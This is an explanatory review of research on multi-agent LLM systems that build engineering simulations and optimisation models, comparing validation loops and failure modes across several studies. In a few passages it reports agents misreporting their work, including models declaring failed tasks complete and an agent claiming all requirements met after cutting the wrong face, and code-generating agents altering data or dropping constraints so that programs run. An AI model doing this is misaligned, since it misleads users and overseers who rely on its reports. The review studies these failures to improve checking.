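Lei and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 stand in for the engineer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered MarkovSim's agents. Opus reviewed the work 134 times and corrected it 27 times. Every correction concerned what the simulation should represent, such as the direction of a load or the geometry in a drawing, not the code. The agents could debug their software from error messages but needed help interpreting the request. A real engineer might give worse answers than Opus 4.8, or might know things about the structure that aren't in any document.

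### How topology optimisation works

A beam simulation analyses a shape that somebody has already chosen. Topology optimisation looks for the shape. The program divides the available space into small elements and gives each one a density, ρ, between 0 for empty and 1 for solid. In the most common version, it then looks for the densities that make the structure as stiff as possible with a limited amount of material:

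minimise C = Fᵀu, subject to K(ρ)u = F and V(ρ) ≤ V_max

Here F contains the loads, u the movements of the nodes, and K the stiffness of the structure, which depends on the densities. V is the volume of material and V_max is its limit. The compliance C measures how much the structure deforms under its loads, so a low value means a stiff structure.

The program starts from an initial layout and solves the finite element equations. It then calculates how much C would change if each density changed slightly, moves material to where it helps most, and repeats until the layout settles. The adjoint method finds the effects of all the densities on one quantity by solving at most one additional system of equations. Changing the densities one at a time to measure their effects would be very slow, as one of the programs in the study by Park and Chung had 12,800 of them.

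An optimisation can converge without an error message and still produce a useless design. Solid and empty elements may alternate in a checkerboard pattern, because simple finite elements overestimate the stiffness of that pattern. The layout may also contain grey areas of intermediate density, which have no clear meaning if the part has to be made from solid steel. A filter counters checkerboards by averaging each density with those of its neighbours within a chosen radius. Projection counters grey areas by pushing densities towards 0 or 1, and the parameter β sets how strongly. In an example that Park and Chung reproduce from earlier work, different filter and projection settings for the same problem led to different shapes after 162 to 312 iterations.

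### The three loops of TopOptAgents

TopOptAgents, Park and Chung's team of agents, has three refinement loops, each at a different point where it can catch errors. In the first, the Scientist (GPT-4o-mini) turns the user's request into a structured specification, and the Validator (GPT-4.1-mini) checks the specification against the request. The Validator also runs an ordinary program that looks for missing values, badly proportioned elements and a filter radius that doesn't suit the mesh. It repairs simple faults itself and returns the others to the Scientist. A Planner then breaks the programming into small tasks.

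In the second loop, the Coder (GPT-5.1) writes the program, starting from a skeleton for a simple beam, and the Executor runs it. If the run fails or an output is missing, the Reviewer (GPT-4.1-mini) reads the error and tells the Coder what to change.

The third loop begins only after the optimisation has produced a design. The Critic (GPT-4o) receives the original request, the specification, the code and images of the results. It applies four criteria in a fixed order:

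1. **Output validity:** the files exist and contain something meaningful.
2. **Problem formulation:** the objective, constraints, supports and loads match the intended problem.
3. **Convergence:** the optimiser finished properly and the progress plots have settled.
4. **Design quality:** the material is connected and clearly solid or empty, without checkerboards or very thin members.

If a design fails, the Critic acts on the first criterion the design does not meet, chooses an agent to make the repair and writes instructions for it. Handling the criteria in order saves work, because sharpening a design's edges is of little use if the design is for the wrong load.

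The first of the three problems in Park and Chung's comparison with GPT-5.4 Thinking was a cantilever, a beam held at one end, which appears in many tutorials. A single pass was enough to solve it. The second was a version of the MBB beam, a standard test case named after a German aerospace company, with the load moved to an unusual position. The team succeeded in all ten trials and the single pass in eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The third was the L-shaped beam, where the goal was to minimize stress instead of compliance. The team succeeded eight times and the single pass once.

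Harder problems also needed more refinement. In the paper's table of retry counts, one cantilever trial in ten needed a retry, although the text puts the number at zero. Two of the MBB trials needed one retry each. For the L-shaped beam, the table lists refinement in 80% of trials and a range of 2 to 12 retries, which seems to exclude the trials without any. If eight of the ten trials were refined and eight succeeded, at least six of the refined trials succeeded. That suggests a high correction rate, though the corruption rate remains unknown.

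The team also had some help with the L-shaped beam, because the software adds material from earlier studies to the Scientist's instructions when a request mentions stress. The instructions grow from about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 5,800. This added material makes it unclear how much of the team's success comes from the loops. The success criterion is also fairly lenient, since two layouts can both meet it even if one has a much higher peak stress.

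In one of the repairs the paper traces, the user had asked for a load at the top corner of the right edge of the L's horizontal arm. The arm is 0.4 units high, but the Scientist spread the load between heights of about 0.37 and 0.43, so half of it lay in the empty space above the arm, where a force has no effect on the structure. The Validator could not repair the fault itself and sent it back to the Scientist, which moved the load to between 0.3375 and 0.4, entirely on solid material. The team fixed this at the specification stage, before it wrote any code.

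A second specification repair is less convincing. The Scientist had put the same kind of load 0.6 units from the left, although the right edge is at 1.0. The Validator moved it to the edge and narrowed it to span heights from 0.25 to 0.35, and the checks passed. But the user had asked for the top corner, at a height of 0.4. The revision fixed the horizontal position but left the load too low, so the specification would be scored as wrong against the request both before and after the repair.

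In the code loop, the Coder called a function that FEniCS doesn't have, and the program crashed. The Reviewer found that the program already set the support correctly without that call and told the Coder to delete it. The next run succeeded. In another case, the Reviewer's advice led to a new error, which the following run exposed. Park and Chung take this as evidence that the loop tolerates bad advice, but this holds only for advice that causes another crash. If the Reviewer had told the Coder to delete a line that held the beam in place in one direction, the program might have run and passed this stage with a support missing.

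The Critic caught almost the same kind of fault that the Validator had left behind. The optimisation had converged, but the load was at the middle of the right edge instead of its upper end. The Critic compared the result with the request and sent the problem back to have the load position corrected. In another trial, it found that the team had limited the stress when the user had asked to limit the volume of material.

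Park and Chung argue that only a check comparing the finished design with the user's request can detect such failures. This seems too strong, because the load position and the choice of constraint were already in the specification, and the Validator's job includes comparing the specification with the request. The Critic was useful here as a second reader, but a more reliable Validator would have caught the errors before a full optimisation ran.

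Checkerboards and grey areas, by contrast, appear only once the optimiser has produced a layout. In one trial, the filter radius was too small for the mesh, and the design came out as a checkerboard. The Critic identified the pattern in the image and requested a larger radius, which reduced the problem. In another, it detected large grey areas and made β rise faster in the later iterations. Both faults and their remedies are well known, and Park and Chung acknowledge that the Critic may be limited to problems that are common in its training data.

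### Code that runs but gives the wrong physics

Software engineers call it an oracle problem when they have no authoritative answer to test a program against. Simulations often have this problem, since people run them to find out something they don't know. In *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation*, Shende and Camburn (2026) tried to get around it by having a vision model look at the animation a program produces.

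Their team of agents first turns the request into a description of the physics and a list of technical requirements. It also writes criteria for the finished animation, for example that a wave should travel smoothly from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the program and gets up to five attempts to make it run. The software then extracts eight evenly spaced frames from the animation, and Sonnet 4.5 marks each criterion as passed, failed or uncertain. If the score is below 85%, a smaller model decides whether the requirements or the code are at fault and sends feedback to the agent responsible. The loop runs for at most ten iterations and returns the version with the highest score.

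The researchers first tried to extract the numbers from inside the programs. That failed for some complicated simulations because each program stored its data differently. But images are available whenever a program draws something. The whole process cost about 20 cents per animation.

The average score across seven scenarios was 91%, and six reached the threshold. In four cases, the researchers also compared the team's program with one written in a single attempt. They judged all four of the team's animations correct but found serious faults in three of the single-attempt ones. One showed a fluid flowing past an obstacle without the swirling wake it should have had. Another, a simulation of electromagnetic waves, broke up into a checkerboard of numerical errors. Both programs kept running despite these faults, which a person would notice at a glance.

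The 91% is hard to interpret because the validator inside the loop also produced the final scores. The loop revises its output to satisfy that validator and keeps the highest-scoring version, so any error the validator tends to miss can survive and still receive a high score. The paper's main comparison figure, a success rate of about 40% for single attempts, comes from a 2023 study of GPT-4 on other problems. Shende and Camburn call their results preliminary and ask for larger controlled studies.

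The one scenario that missed the threshold was a false rejection. It simulated the Gray-Scott model, in which two chemicals react and spread to form patterns. The animation was correct, but the validator rejected it for not conserving energy, which this system loses by design. A wrong criterion can do more damage in a loop than in a final inspection, because the coder may break a correct program while trying to meet it. The validator also initially classified a slow convection simulation as static because little changed between images, and the simulation took several iterations to pass. Nobody independently checked the six accepted scenarios, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

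Eight images also give limited information about motion. In a ten-second animation, they would be more than a second apart. The system scales oscillations to between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, so a fast one could complete several cycles between two images and appear slow or even still. One of the paper's example criteria is that colliding particles conserve momentum. This is also difficult to judge by eye, but a program that recorded the particles' masses and velocities could check it by calculation.

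*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took this second approach on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,200 examples of everyday physics in three dimensions, such as bouncing balls and falling cloth, with 200 reserved for testing. Experts wrote 436 checks for the test tasks from the instructions, without seeing any program. One check requires a ball's first rebound to reach between 60% and 95% of the height it fell from. The software reads positions and speeds directly from the physics engine, the program that calculates the motion. The experts' own solutions pass 98.6% of the checks.

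While building the benchmark, the researchers had several models draft programs for 1,400 instructions. For 64.2% of the instructions, at least one draft ran without an error, but only 30.7% had a draft that ran and showed the intended scene. So for about half of the instructions with a running draft, no draft did what was intended, and error messages would not have revealed this.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, passed 23.8% of the experts' checks. Even the programs that ran passed only about a third of the tests of laws such as conservation of momentum and energy. Two vision models rated its videos much more favorably, with GPT-4o scoring their physical plausibility at 3.6 out of 5 and Gemini 2.0 Pro at 3.5. The ratings and the conservation tests covered different selections of tasks, so they are not directly comparable, and current vision models may well be stricter. Still, the ratings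 give some reason to doubt that a plausible video means correct physics.

Xie and colleagues also built a team from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with separately trained copies for writing, correcting and refining programs. The team passed 70.6% of the checks. The same model passed 32.1% after training as a single agent, and an untrained team passed 30.4%, so neither training nor dividing the work was enough by itself. Removing the corrector lowered the trained team's score to 52.8%, partly because a program that crashes fails all its checks.

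The corrector runs only when a program crashes. The examples it learned from included physical faults, such as a ball that gains height with every bounce, but it never receives a program that has such a fault and still runs. The benchmark's checks on positions and speeds can detect these faults, but the researchers leave sending the results back for repair to future work.

### Faults that later steps build on

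All the teams described so far write a complete program before they check its result. MarkovSim instead builds its model in steps, for example geometry, then material, then supports, and tries each step on a temporary copy. It first checks whether the step runs. The agent then checks whether the step represents the intended physics by reading properties back from the model and, where necessary, looking at an image of it. The step becomes part of the model only after it passes both checks.

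Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems in Abaqus three times each. Sixteen of the 18 runs passed, meaning the requested quantity was within 10% of a published value that the agents did not have. The agents made 134 repairs, and 117 corrected a fault within the step where it arose. The other 17 dealt with eight faults that had passed their own step's checks and entered the model. Four were departures from the plan that a check should have caught, and that the same check did catch in other runs. Two came from details the plan did not cover. The remaining two were conflicts between steps that were each sound on their own, so no check on a single step could have found them.

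The team repaired seven of the eight. The eighth, a mismatch of units between two steps, was discovered only when the agent extracted the results. By then nearly the whole model depended on it, and the attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer. In the other failed run, the stress had the right size but the wrong sign, which confuses tension with compression. Both kinds of check and Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the engineer, missed this. Lei and colleagues recommend fixed checks that compare quantities across steps, which might catch a unit mismatch early.

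Other recent agent teams fail on a similar share of problems. *A Multi-AI-agent Framework Enabling End-to-end Finite Element Analysis* (2026) presents AbaqusAgent, a team for solid mechanics whose six agents interpret the request, plan the analysis, write the input, run it, review it and draw the results. It succeeded on 43 of 50 problems (86%).

Newer language models make fewer errors for a check to catch. In *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling* (2026), a team of agents running on Claude Opus 5 built a tunnel model twelve times, and all twelve models passed an audit. When the researchers removed the audit step from the team's own workflow, the team still built all twelve, and eleven passed. One failure in twelve could be chance. When the researchers removed the skill modules, which hold task-specific instructions for the agents, the team failed to build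 a single model.

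## Checking that an open-ended engineering solution is feasible

The force on a beam's support has one correct value, so an agent's answer is either right or wrong. Scheduling, planning and control problems often have more than one workable solution. Two engineers may write different but workable timetables for the same buses because they weigh cost against waiting time differently, or because one accepts a slightly worse plan that is simpler.

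*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flat roof that needs solar panels. The panels must produce 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, fit into 420 square metres and all face the same way, at the lowest cost. The paper's team of agents, also called EngiAgent, chose 3 small panels and 102 large ones for €16,200, which is the cheapest design. But 105 large panels would also work and cost only €75 more, while 104 would produce about 240 kilowatt-hours a year too little.

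A solution is feasible if it uses the given data and satisfies every mandatory physical, safety and operating constraint. Both 105-panel designs are feasible and the 104-panel one is not, however well an agent explains it. A feasible design can still be poor. Using 105 of the most expensive panels would also pass, but it would cost €18,375. For design problems, *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives zero to any design that breaks a constraint and scores only feasible designs for quality.

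In optimisation software, "feasible" has a narrower meaning. A solver reports a solution as feasible when it satisfies the constraints in the program, but the solver can't detect a constraint that the program leaves out. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems that combine several parts. The solver found feasible solutions 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct.

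### Four kinds of failure

Zhou and colleagues sort the failures into vague modelling, altered data, violated physics and excessive constraints. The roof can illustrate all four.

In vague modelling, an agent uses impressive terms but gives no variables or equations. For example, it might recommend an "adaptive multi-criteria layout" without calculating how many panels to buy.

Altered data can make a wrong design look better than the right one. Suppose the program assumes that each kilowatt of panels yields 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year instead of the 1,450 given in the task. It will choose 102 panels for €15,685 and report that they meet the target. The design appears to save €515, but the panels would produce only about 48,400 kilowatt-hours a year.

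A program violates physics if, for example, it leaves out the equation that ties the energy to the number of panels. The cheapest design then has no panels, yet the program still reports 50,000 kilowatt-hours. Excessive constraints can rule out every solution. For example, no design will pass if the program requires the panels to meet demand every hour, including at night.

Vague modelling and excessive constraints are usually easy to notice because the team ends up without any numbers, but altered data and violated physics can't be noticed this way. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that only 21% to 31% of failures are pure coding errors, which the model can fix when it is sent the solver's error messages.

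### Sending an error to the right agent

EngiAgent has five agents for the usual stages of an optimisation project. The Analyzer turns the problem text into a structured list of decisions, data, constraints and goals, and records where in the text each number came from. The Modeler writes the program, usually with Pyomo, a Python library for describing optimisation problems. The Verifier compares the program with the original text. The Solver then runs the program under a time limit and returns a result or an error. The Evaluator reads the problem, analysis, code and result, and recommends either accepting the solution or starting again.

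A sixth component, the coordinator, is a language model that chooses which agent works next and tells it what to repair, based on the latest feedback and a shared record of earlier errors. Zhou and colleagues call it fully connected because it can send work from any agent to any other. Park and Chung's Critic makes a similar choice, but only when it has a finished design to review.

In one of the paper's examples, the solver found no solution to a problem about an electricity network. A bus is a point in the network where lines, generators and users connect. The power flowing into each bus must equal the power flowing out, but the equations for Bus 2 could not balance. The coordinator flagged a possible mismatch between the users' demand and the buses in the program, and had the Verifier check the program against the problem. The Verifier confirmed the mismatch. The coordinator then had the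 Modeler rewrite the balance equations with a separate list of users for each bus, and the repair succeeded.

The fixed version of EngiAgent has the same agents, but they always work in the same order, and an unsatisfactory result goes back to the Analyzer. Zhou and colleagues don't show the Bus 2 error in this version, but the Analyzer would probably reread a problem it may have already understood. The Modeler would then rewrite the whole program, and might repeat the mistake or introduce a new one. A targeted repair leaves more of the correct work unchanged, so it should have a lower corruption rate, though the paper doesn't report one.

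The coordinator sends other errors to different agents. When a faulty import crashed a program, the coordinator sent the error to the Modeler, which needed two attempts to fix it. When an equation for stored energy made a linear problem nonlinear, the coordinator asked the Analyzer for a different formulation, because the error was in the mathematics, not the code.

The coordinator can also get stuck repeating the same repair, so the software tracks failures and forces a switch to a different agent when the same failure keeps recurring.

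The loop's other way to avoid getting stuck is to check programs leniently, which I find harder to defend. Zhou and colleagues describe the Verifier as strict, but it is instructed to pass a program by default. It may reject a program only if the goal is reversed, a core law such as the balance of supply and demand is missing, or key decision-makers are left out. Its instructions also encourage relaxing or removing constraints as a compromise when a problem is unsolvable. After more than five rejections in a row, the software tells the Verifier to relax its standards, and after more than eight, to relax them further.

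This helps the loop finish, but a program that has failed nine checks deserves more suspicion than a first draft. Removing a constraint may also turn the problem into one that nobody asked about. If the roof were too small for the panels, the useful answer would be that no design fits.

### How the benchmark judges feasibility

The researchers tested EngiAgent on 53 tasks, which they took from peer-reviewed papers and rewrote as self-contained problems with all the necessary data. Of these, 21 are about markets and competing decision-makers, 12 are about scheduling and allocating resources, 10 are about planning and design, and 10 are about controlling autonomous systems such as groups of drones. Most of the programs that agents wrote for these tasks had between 5 and 20 constraints, but some had more than 50.

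Two experts identified the mandatory constraints for each task, and a senior expert settled any disagreement. To decide whether a solution was feasible, the researchers checked its numbers against the data and the constraints rather than asking a language model, and human experts confirmed the verdict.

The experts initially disagreed on 4 of the 53 tasks. One of these is to schedule two generators, a wind farm and an energy store over eight hours, with 100 megawatt-hours in the store at the start. One expert wanted to require the store to end with a minimum amount of energy, because running it empty could cause trouble later. The others considered this a matter of policy, since the task doesn't cover what happens after the eighth hour, and their view prevailed. That seems right for a benchmark, but an operator who needs the store the next morning would have to add the requirement.

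Zhou and colleagues compared EngiAgent with a single plain prompt and three existing agent systems. The table gives the share of tasks with a feasible solution, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Best earlier method | EngiAgent, fixed pipeline | EngiAgent, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.55% (4) | 47.17% (25) | 64.15% (34) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.77% (2) | 39.62% (21) | 50.94% (27) |
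| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.30% (15) | 67.92% (36) | 75.47% (40) |

The fixed pipeline already achieves most of the improvement, so the agents and their instructions contribute more than flexible routing does. The coordinator adds nine, six and four tasks. Any one of these differences could be chance, since there are only 53 tasks and the paper gives a single result per configuration, but all three are gains, which makes a real benefit more likely.

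The large gap between EngiAgent and the earlier methods is less informative than it looks, because those methods were designed for different work. ResearchAgent automates machine-learning experiments, DS-Agent does data science, and MM-Agent writes mathematical models. The researchers gave them the same solver and fixed errors that stopped their programs from running, but kept their original instructions, whereas EngiAgent's Modeler has a long list of rules for avoiding common mistakes in Pyomo. The comparison shows that a team prepared for these problems does much better than systems built for other tasks. All three language models used are also old by now, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a team could achieve with current ones.

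### Numbers without a solution

DS-Agent's results show most clearly why a numerical answer is a poor measure of success. With GPT-4o, it returned numbers for 33 tasks (62.26%) but feasible solutions for only 3 (5.66%). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it returned numbers for 32 tasks, none of them feasible. Most of its answers did not match the data or broke a constraint. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a general weakness of code-generating methods, which often change the data or the constraints to get a program to run.

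With GPT-4o, EngiAgent and its coordinator returned numbers for 35 tasks, and 34 of these answers were feasible. When the system failed, it almost always returned no number. I think this matters at least as much as the higher success rate, because a user will notice a missing answer but may act on a wrong one. The results also suggest that the lenient Verifier did little visible harm on these tasks.

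The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, again using GPT-4o. Without the detailed instructions, EngiAgent returned fewer numbers and fewer feasible solutions. Without the Verifier, feasibility dropped sharply, and the agents again omitted constraints and used inconsistent data. A reviewer that passes most programs can therefore still be useful if it catches the worst ones. Forced switching did not noticeably change the quality of the solutions, but it saved some retries.

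The coordinator costs little. With GPT-4o, a task took about 11 minutes and cost $0.51, against $0.47 for the fixed pipeline. The coordinator was cheaper than the pipeline with the other two models, at $0.67 against $0.90 for Gemini and $0.07 against $0.09 for DeepSeek, perhaps because it repeated fewer steps. Dividing the GPT-4o costs by the success rates gives about $0.80 per feasible solution for the coordinator, $1.00 for the pipeline and $2.30 for DS-Agent. A single plain prompt is cheapest, at about $0.35, but it solved only three tasks, and someone would still have to find those three among the 12 for which it returned numbers.

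### Constraints that newer models miss

Newer models still return answers that don't solve the problem, but less often than older models did. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for 100 problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, then ran the programs on 4,577 sets of data. The models could revise a program up to four times if it crashed, returned output in the wrong form or ran too slowly. An answer counted as correct if it satisfied the constraints and, for optimisation problems, was the best possible.

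When GPT-5.3-Codex described the problem to OR-Tools, an established solver, it returned answers in 78.6% of cases and correct ones in 70.2%, so about one in nine of the answers it returned was wrong. When it wrote its own search procedure in Python, nearly one in five was wrong. A solver handles the search reliably, so the model has fewer ways to make mistakes, but the model still has to translate the problem correctly.

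The researchers examined 750 cases in which a program that used OR-Tools returned an answer that broke the constraints of the reference solution. Every one came from a mistranslation of the text. In 38% of the cases, the model had silently dropped one or two constraints from a long description. In 16%, it had substituted a familiar problem for the one described. Another 36% came from an ambiguous output format, which is partly a fault of the test, and the rest came from misread markers in the data. The revision loop could not catch any of these errors because it only checked that the program ran in time and returned output in the right form.

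One way to look for a missing constraint is to change a number and solve the problem again. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes ReLoop, a method that automates this test and raised the share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1% with a Claude Opus model. If the roof's energy target rises to 60,000 kilowatt-hours and the cost stays the same, the program probably omits the target. The change must be large enough to affect the result of a correct program. The panels cover only about 203 square metres, so lowering the area limit from 420 to 400 would change nothing even in a correct program. Lowering it to 200 would test the limit, because no design would then fit.

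*ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) uses a stricter check for problems with linear constraints. Agents often write a problem as mathematics before they turn it into code. ORSMT uses a logic solver to search for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. Such a counterexample helps locate the faulty constraint. If the solver proves that none exists, the two versions allow exactly the same plans, and a further check compares how they rank those plans.

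Across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, repairs based on this check raised the share of outputs whose mathematics and code matched from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that matched and also had the correct answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. The mathematics and code can match while both omit the same requirement, so something still has to compare them with the original request.

### When the last judge is a language model

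Zhou and colleagues also scored the solutions from 0 to 10 on the quality of the modelling and reasoning. The four criteria were extracting information, applying engineering knowledge, balancing several goals and handling uncertainty. People often give a language model this kind of rubric when an open-ended problem has no answer key. The scores of feasible and infeasible solutions overlapped substantially. Some solutions that exceeded a device's capacity or failed to conserve energy could still score well because they were clearly written and coherent.

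Choosing a system by its average score can mean choosing the one that produces far fewer feasible solutions. With DeepSeek-V3, MM-Agent had the highest average score of all the methods, 8.12, but produced only three feasible solutions. EngiAgent with its coordinator averaged 7.24 and produced 40. Based on the published figures, MM-Agent's infeasible solutions averaged about 8.1, while EngiAgent's feasible ones averaged 7.5.

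The scores give some information about feasibility. With GPT-4o, EngiAgent's feasible solutions averaged 8.1 and the rest about 7.0. But the scores separate the two groups poorly, which is unsurprising because none of the four criteria covers whether the numbers satisfy the constraints. A language model asked to check exactly that might do better.

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In its system, a language model proposes changes to a building's structure, such as an extra wall, and a structural analysis program calculates whether the building meets the limits for wind and earthquakes. The system accepts only designs that pass this calculation. The researchers then replaced only this final check, using a language model that saw the brief, the limits and the design.

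With the language model as judge, the loop accepted designs in 49.4% of runs, but only 20.6% of runs produced a compliant design, so 58% of the accepted designs were infeasible. The share was about the same, 57%, with a stronger model as judge. With the structural calculation as the judge, 77.8% of runs ended in a compliant design. The language model's mistaken verdicts also prompted repairs that used 44% of the loop's evaluations.

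The language model had no results from the structural analysis, so this was a hard test. Few engineers could tell from a list of dimensions how far a tower would sway in an earthquake. A language model given the calculated movements would presumably make fewer mistakes, but calculating them is most of the work of checking a design, and an ordinary program can then compare them with the limits.

An unreliable judge is more dangerous in a loop than in a single review. Suppose a judge accepts 25% of infeasible designs, and the team replaces each rejected design with another infeasible one. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the judge accepts one of them within five rounds is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The chance is even higher if the judge becomes more lenient after repeated rejections, as EngiAgent's Verifier does.

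Many of the teams in this field rely on a language model to judge their designs. Park and Chung's loop ends when a language model approves the design, and EngiAgent's Evaluator is also a language model. EngiAgent still got good results, probably because a solver had already enforced whatever constraints the program contained. The separate checks and the human experts who confirmed feasibility were part of the benchmark, so a user who runs EngiAgent on a new problem won't have them. A language model can still help find faults and suggest repairs, but accepting a design should depend on a calculation wherever one is possible.

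Agents using current models also tend to accept their own faulty work. Gao and colleagues ran seven models, each working alone, on tasks in professional engineering software. On the design-optimisation tasks, 73% of the 231 runs scored zero. The strongest models overall were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all kinds of task, Claude Opus 5 had declared the work complete in 74% of its failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 87%. In one case, an agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part and reported that it had met every requirement.

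A calculation can enforce only the constraints included in it. In the main test by Jiang and colleagues, 91.3% of designs passed the checks inside the loop when DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the changes, but only 35.6% also passed separate simulations of earthquakes and wind and a rule about the proportions of the beams. The loop had often made the columns so thick that the beams between them became too short for their depth. When the researchers built the beam rule into the loop, the share of designs passing the original checks fell to 61.5%, but the share passing everything rose to 45.4%.

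## Which roles help, and what happens when the reviewer agrees too readily

EngiAgent's Verifier was useful even though it passed most programs, but it is hard to tell from one complete system which roles a team needs. *Optimizing Collaboration of LLM based Agents for Finite Element Analysis* (Tian and Zhang, 2024) compared small teams made up of different roles. The version revised in November 2025 reports 1,120 trials, in which each of seven teams attempted four tasks 40 times each. Every agent ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already weaker than GPT-4 in 2023, so the differences between teams are more informative than the success rates.

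### Seven teams on four tasks

Every team has a Coder, which writes programs for FEniCS. Some also have an Executor, which runs the programs, and most have a Critic, which is told to act as a FEniCS expert and not to write code. One team pairs the Coder with an Executor, another pairs it with a Critic, and a third has all three. The other four have a Coder, a Critic and an extra reviewer, with or without an Executor. The extra reviewer is either a second Critic or a Rebuttal agent, which is told to think differently from the Critic.

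The tasks come from MechAgents and concern a square elastic plate, 1 metre on each side, with its left edge fixed. Task 1 stretches the plate by moving the right edge 0.1 metres. Task 2 moves that edge up instead, which shears the plate. Task 3 adds a circular hole in the middle, and Task 4 also requires the shear stress.

A trial counted as a task success if the program ran and its result matched the request and a reference picture. For Tasks 3 and 4, the researchers also inspected the stress formula and material constants in the code. Each conversation could last at most 12 turns. If a team had no Executor, the researchers ran its program after the conversation ended.

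On the sheared plate, the team of Coder, Executor and Critic succeeded in 6 of 40 trials (15%). With a second Critic, it succeeded in 4 (10%), while a team with a Rebuttal agent succeeded in 25%. On the two tasks where the plate had a hole, only the team of Coder, Executor and Critic produced a matching picture. It did so twice on each task, or in 4 of 80 trials, while the other six teams produced none in 480 trials. No team passed the physics inspection in any trial.

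Tian and Zhang favour the team of three because its roles complement each other. Its lead on the plates with a hole is probably real, though it rests on four successes. It was not the best team on the sheared plate.

### What the Executor and the Critic each contribute

On the stretched plate, the agents generally fixed the errors that the Executor reported. The Executor was less useful on the sheared plate, where 92.4% of failures were boundary-condition errors, which do not always produce an error message.

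The 2024 version of the study shows more clearly how the two roles combine. On the plates without a hole, the Coder and Executor succeeded in up to 97.5% of trials, the Coder and Critic in 77.5%, and all three together in 82.5%. On the plates with a hole, only the three together succeeded, in 12.5% of trials.

Adding a Critic therefore seems to have hurt performance on the easy tasks and helped on the hard one. This fits the break-even condition, since the Coder and Executor already succeeded almost every time on the easy tasks. On the plate with a hole, the Coder often responded to an error message by changing one line without changing related lines, so the error returned. A Critic that had read the same message could guide the Coder to a more complete repair. Without an Executor, however, the Critic tended to trust programs that would not run or would draw the wrong picture.

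Adding a Planner to the Coder and Executor lowered their success rate on the stretched plate to 57.5%. The request no longer named FEniCS, so the Planner could choose the finite element software, but only FEniCS was installed. Even among trials that used FEniCS, the team with all four roles did slightly worse than the same team without a Planner.

The tasks look considerably harder in one version of the study than in the other. On the sheared plate, the Coder, Executor and Critic succeeded in 82.5% of trials in the 2024 version and 15% in the revised one. The revised version describes its success criteria in more detail, and stricter scoring may account for much of the drop, so rates from the two versions may not be comparable.

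### How the reviewers came to approve faulty work

Tian and Zhang describe reviewers that agree with faulty work. In one example, the Critic wanted every edge of the plate to have a boundary condition, so it advised the Coder to set the movement of the top and bottom edges to zero, which holds them in place. The Coder did so, although the user had asked for these edges to be free. In some trials, such a suggestion led the Coder to draw a wrong picture after it had already drawn the correct one.

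The instructions made this more likely. The Coder had to rewrite its program whenever an expert made a suggestion, so it could not reject bad advice. The Critic was supposed to find errors, but its instructions stressed correct use of the software and did not mention comparing the result with the user's request.

The Rebuttal agent was meant to challenge the Critic, but it often endorsed the Critic's diagnosis even when it was wrong. Its contradictory instructions were to "always think differently from Critic" and to reach "a common solution" with it. A team with a Rebuttal agent still had the highest reported success rate on the sheared plate. The difference, ten successes against six, could be chance, but it gives no reason to drop the role.

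The second failure is premature consensus, in which the agents settle on an answer before any of them has examined it properly. In a typical exchange in the team with two Critics, the Executor reported that the code ran, the first Critic replied that it looked good, the second Critic said the same, and the team accepted the program. The second Critic had mostly repeated the first one's assessment, so its approval added little evidence that the program was correct. On the sheared plate, all 36 of this team's failures were programs that ran with a wrong boundary condition.

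A redundant reviewer also takes up turns. If the agents speak in rotation, a 12-turn limit allows four rounds with three agents but only three rounds with four. Successful trials contained more text than failed ones, on average about 13,200 tokens against 11,400 for the team of three. Tian and Zhang conclude that longer discussion helps. Successful trials may also be longer because a Critic that notices a fault has more to discuss.

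The evidence that a second Critic does harm is weak. The difference between four successes and six could easily be chance, and for this comparison the researchers report significant differences in the amount of text, not in the success rate. In the 2024 version, adding a second Critic to a team without an Executor raised success on the stretched plate from 77.5% to 90%. Still, a second reviewer with the same model and instructions is probably a poor use of a limited conversation.

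### A convincing picture with the wrong stress formula

The third failure appeared in programs that had passed every earlier check. Some of the matching pictures for the plate with a hole came from programs with the right geometry and boundary conditions but the wrong relation between stress and deformation. For a thin elastic plate, the correct relation is

σ = E/(1 + ν) ε + Eν/(1 − ν²) tr(ε) I

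Here σ is the stress and ε the strain, which measures how much the material deforms. E is the stiffness, and tr(ε) is the sum of the strains in the plate's two directions. I is the identity matrix, which applies the second term to the direct stresses but not to the shear stress. Poisson's ratio, ν, is how much a strip narrows, relative to its lengthening, when something pulls on its ends. The agents had written

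σ = 2Eν/(1 − ν²) ε + E/(1 + ν) tr(ε) I

The agents had in effect swapped the two coefficients and doubled one of them. The task gave the plate a stiffness of 1 gigapascal and a Poisson's ratio of 0.3. With the agents' formula, a stretched strip would narrow by 0.54% for every 1% it lengthened, instead of 0.3%, which is more than is possible for an elastic material with the same properties in every direction. The shear stress for a given distortion would be 14% too low. But the strip's resistance to stretching would be only about 1% too high, so an agent that checked only the pulling force would find nothing wrong.

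Tian and Zhang call this a gap between verification and validation, because the program ran but its physics was wrong. They use "verification" to mean that a program executes, which is looser than the usual engineering meaning. The user had asked for a linear elastic plate and supplied its constants, but the program solved different equations. Verification in the usual sense would have caught this without measurements on a real plate. A Critic could have done it by simulating a plain strip under tension and checking whether the ratio of narrowing to stretching matched the Poisson's ratio of 0.3 in the request.

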